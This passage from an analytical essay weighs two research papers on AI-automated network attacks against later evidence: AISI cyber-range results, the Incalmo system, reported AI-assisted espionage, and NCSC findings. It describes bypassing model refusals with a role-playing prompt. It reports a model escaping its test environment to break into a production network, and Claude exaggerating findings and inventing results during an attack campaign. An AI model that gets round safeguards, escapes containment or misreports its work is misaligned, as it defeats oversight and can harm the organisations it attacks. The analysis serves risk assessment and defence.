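Because of this restriction, the experiment leaves out things real attackers would do. Wei and colleagues mention adding a web browser, correcting prompts by hand and using more powerful training methods. Their results may therefore understate what an expert could get the same agent to do on the same budget.

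They also cite SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed in 2024. Under the bill, a model fine-tuned (trained further) with less than a set amount of computing would have counted as a "covered model derivative", subject to the same rules as the original. A test with a fixed budget fits that approach well. But of the five methods, only self-training changes the model, and its results were the least convincing. A rule about fine-tuned models would not obviously cover an attacker who runs the original model thirty times.

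## The authors' warnings, checked against later tests and attacks

Both papers contain warnings that go beyond their own experiments. Xu and colleagues forecast where AI-driven attacks were heading, and Wei and colleagues argued that auditors were underestimating these attacks. Much more evidence exists now, although it shows what models can do more clearly than who is using them.

### Automating what follows a breach

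Xu and colleagues expected language models to take over post-breach attacks as the models improved, and pointed to how far GPT-4 had surpassed GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 had mostly followed plans that people wrote, which weakens the argument. A better model might follow such plans more reliably and still be unable to work out its own route through a network.

In 2025 models were still bad at that. Singer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built 40 test networks of 22 to 50 machines, some based on real breaches. One imitated the 2017 attack on the credit agency Equifax, in which intruders took over two web servers, found unencrypted passwords on one of them and used them to reach the company's databases. The best existing set-up was Claude Sonnet 4 with a command line and a prompt the researchers wrote with an expert's help. It reached a critical machine or database in only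 3 of the 40 networks. The models followed irrelevant leads, got commands wrong and lost access to machines they had already taken over.

The researchers then built Incalmo, in which the model only decides what to do next, such as scanning a network or infecting a particular server. Specialised software agents carry out each task with standard attack methods, and other programs keep track of the network and what has been stolen. With the same model, Incalmo succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. Haiku 3.5, a smaller and cheaper model, also succeeded in most of the networks.

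Xu and colleagues had predicted that better models would bring automation, but it came mainly through better software. Incalmo also used only publicly known flaws, and much of its skill came from the people who built the task agents that carried out its attacks. In AutoAttacker, people had supplied the plan instead.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since produced better evidence about the models themselves. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish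 one of these simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The agents began on an attack machine with a network connection but no login details, and had to obtain the password hash of the research network's administrator. As Zorz explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they received only this objective. By contrast, even AutoAttacker's short objective for Pass the Hash named the method and the tool.

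GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, but chance does not explain the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol.

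The conditions were easier than those in a well-run company. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. Security software ran on the machines, but nobody, human or AI, responded to intrusions. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that makes login details harder to steal, was off because it did not work well inside the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

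A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services and domain controllers without first taking over the outward-facing machines. This would be a serious flaw in a test of whole intrusions. It matters less for the forecast about post-breach attacks, because Xu and colleagues also gave AutoAttacker its foothold. But it may have let the models skip some of the movement between machines.

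These models still fail at some tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, tested whether models can find new flaws in real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the "Elite" ones. But finding new flaws is a different skill from moving through a network, and the forecast about moving through networks has held up well, at least where no one is monitoring them.

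### More attacks, or more attackers

Xu and colleagues also warned that attacks would become frequent and stop requiring expertise, but the first could happen without the second. Skilled groups could attack more often because each attack takes less work, while people with no skill remain unable to attack a company.

The best-known early case involved a skilled group. Anthropic (2025), in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against about thirty organisations, and that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as login details that did not work.

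Goodin (2025), in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, reported that outside researchers doubted the attack was as significant as Anthropic suggested. The share of the work a model does is a poor measure of its independence, because the model can type 90% of the commands while people make the few decisions that matter. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats the attack as the point where AI changed from a hacker's assistant into the operator. That seems to overstate AI's role, and Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services.

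The same report describes a July 2026 case, known as the Hugging Face incident after the AI company, in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into a production network. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed login details. Xu and colleagues had isolated AutoAttacker's network to guard against such an escape. These accidents are good evidence that models can break into real systems, but they don't show whether novices can direct models to do so, since nobody was trying to commit a crime.

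In September 2026, Martin noted that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some of that increase may come from existing groups using AI for attacks they used to carry out by hand, so it doesn't establish how much the total number of attacks has risen.

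The NCSC attributes the rise to ready-made attack frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. According to the NCSC, these tools exploit familiar weaknesses and don't let the typical attacker do anything they couldn't do before. But they work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run.

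This fits the first half of the forecast, about frequency, much better than the second. Ready-made frameworks probably reduce the skill an attacker needs, because they come with instructions that AutoAttacker's users would have had to write, but the size of the reduction is unknown. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. Measuring that would require giving novices and experts the same target, with and without the model, and comparing the results.

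### Whether automation favours attackers

Xu and colleagues thought automation would help attackers more than defenders. An attacker needs a model only for the short time after a breach, but a defender would have to run a similar model continuously to catch a rare attack. They therefore expected companies to need much more secure networks, which would cost money and reduce productivity.

The Zero Energy figures allow a rough estimate of the difference. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about $11 an hour, so one agent watching a network all year would cost about $96,000, or some 570 times the price of the attack. The ratio supports Xu and colleagues, but a large company could afford the sum. A defender can also use cheaper detectors, such as those in Xu's other papers, to pick out unusual activity and have the language model examine only that.

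Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gives what seems to be a better reason for the same conclusion. Martin reports Chismon's argument that attackers get a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or doesn't, and automated tools handle such signals well. Defenders often have no equivalent signal. They also work on live systems, where a mistaken firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action. Wei and colleagues made the same point about attackers and verifiers. Chismon's argument does not weaken as models get cheaper, unlike the argument from cost.

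Penetration testing is a partial exception. Xu and colleagues proposed using AutoAttacker to test an organisation's own defences, and a defender who runs an attack agent gets the same clear signal as a criminal. Singer and colleagues suggest that such a test at Equifax might have revealed the exposed passwords and the lack of monitoring before the theft. Someone would still have had to fix both problems, which Chismon considers hard to automate.

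Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported in early November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, had patched more than a thousand in one month. Experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation, but the NCSC's chief executive already saw a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents. Three weeks later, the NCSC described the increase in AI-assisted attacks.

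Flaw counts do not measure how well a company defends its network after a breach. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password hash may need no software flaw at all, and a company that installs every patch can still fail to notice the intruder. The counts mainly reflect how quickly people and models are finding flaws.

### The defences that Xu and colleagues proposed

AutoAttacker depended on getting past the models' refusals, and in 2024 those safeguards were weak. Xu and colleagues asked each of four models ten questions about attack methods. GPT-4 answered one and the others answered none, but with a single role-playing prompt all four answered every question. The researchers knew of no defence that was guaranteed to stop such tricks.

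Safeguards have improved since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in its own tests of attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who could retry freely would still succeed about once in twelve tries if each attempt were independent. But OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. In Wei and colleagues' terms, monitoring makes the model's refusals a stateful target, because earlier attempts count against the attacker. Monitoring probably matters as much as the refusal rate. Safeguards can also obstruct legitimate work. Singer and colleagues could not test some OpenAI models because the company's protections blocked the attacks.

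None of this stops an attacker who uses an open model. The relevant proposal for that case is unlearning, which means removing a model's knowledge of attack techniques. Xu and colleagues warned that it would be hard to verify that the knowledge was gone. Even successful unlearning might achieve little, because much of a model's hacking ability may come from general skill in programming and reasoning, which no developer would want to remove.

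Xu and colleagues' other two proposals concern detection. They expected attackers to keep the model on their own computers so that defenders couldn't get hold of their latest tools. The model's instructions would then have to cross the victim's network boundary, where existing methods for spotting remote-control traffic might catch them. The NCSC finds current frameworks noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be stealthier. Defenders may also have time to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted most of a day, which would have given a security team many chances to intervene, although the test didn't include one.

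The last idea was to look for commands that a model appears to have made up, like GPT-4's attempt to load an attack module that did not exist. This looks less promising now. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, and human administrators make them too. Administrators increasingly use AI tools, so a machine-written command is no longer suspicious in itself.

### Whether tests still understate the risk

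Incalmo is stronger evidence for the warning by Wei and colleagues that tests understate risk than their own experiment is. An auditor who tested Sonnet 4 with the best earlier software would have found that it could attack 3 of 40 networks, but with Incalmo it could attack 37. This comparison goes beyond the rules that Wei and colleagues set, because they allowed the agent no outside help and Incalmo was built by experts, but a real attacker can download Incalmo.

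Repeated attempts also still matter. The first version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. By the pass@k formula, the chance of at least one success in three attempts was about 71 per cent, which is the relevant figure for a group attacking three similar companies.

Evaluators now take some account of this. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges at least once, and it gives average success rates for other tests. OpenAI rechecks its safeguards against earlier successful attacks and uses automated attackers to search for new ones. This is similar to what Wei and colleagues wanted, although it tests the safeguards and not the model's hacking skill. Booz Allen argues that evaluators should assess the model, software and tools together, because testing models in isolation understates the risk.

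Zero Energy raises a different problem, because once a model succeeds in every run, more attempts cannot raise its score. Time and money then become the useful measures. AISI published both, which partly follows the recommendation to plot performance against cost. The original criticism still applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded. Zorz reports AISI's caution that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could improve results, so zero successes should not be taken as the limit of what an attacker could do with that model. Testers can also misjudge how quickly new models will improve. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to hold for much longer.

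Open models are harder to assess because attackers may not use the version the developer tested. If a developer removed knowledge of attack techniques from such a model, someone with a copy could train it on the missing material, and the developer could not prevent this. Wei and colleagues' results on self-training were too inconsistent to show how much such training would add or what it would cost. An auditor would have to try this training and retest the model, at several budgets, before concluding that the removal had made the model safer in a lasting way.

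### The case for publishing

Both papers describe methods that criminals could use. Xu and colleagues took their plans to an internal review board that included ethics and security staff, and argued that their organisation needed to know whether models could attack networks like its own. They also hoped that defenders would learn to recognise new kinds of attack before criminals tried them. Wei and colleagues accept that attackers could adopt their methods, but think the benefits outweigh that risk because poor risk assessments give policymakers and developers a false sense of security.

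The argument is fairly convincing for these two papers, because AutoAttacker was a simple loop around a now-obsolete model, and Wei and colleagues adapted techniques that machine-learning researchers had already published. Incalmo is a harder case because Singer and colleagues released a working system. They told the leading AI companies about their results so the companies could watch for similar use, and they argue that such tools have historically helped defenders more than attackers.

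The NCSC's account of the autumn attacks gives reason to doubt that this will continue, because several of the frameworks used began as tools for authorised testing. The historical argument also assumes that defenders will use what researchers publish. The NCSC says that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. Organisations that neglect those basics are unlikely to run Incalmo against their own networks.
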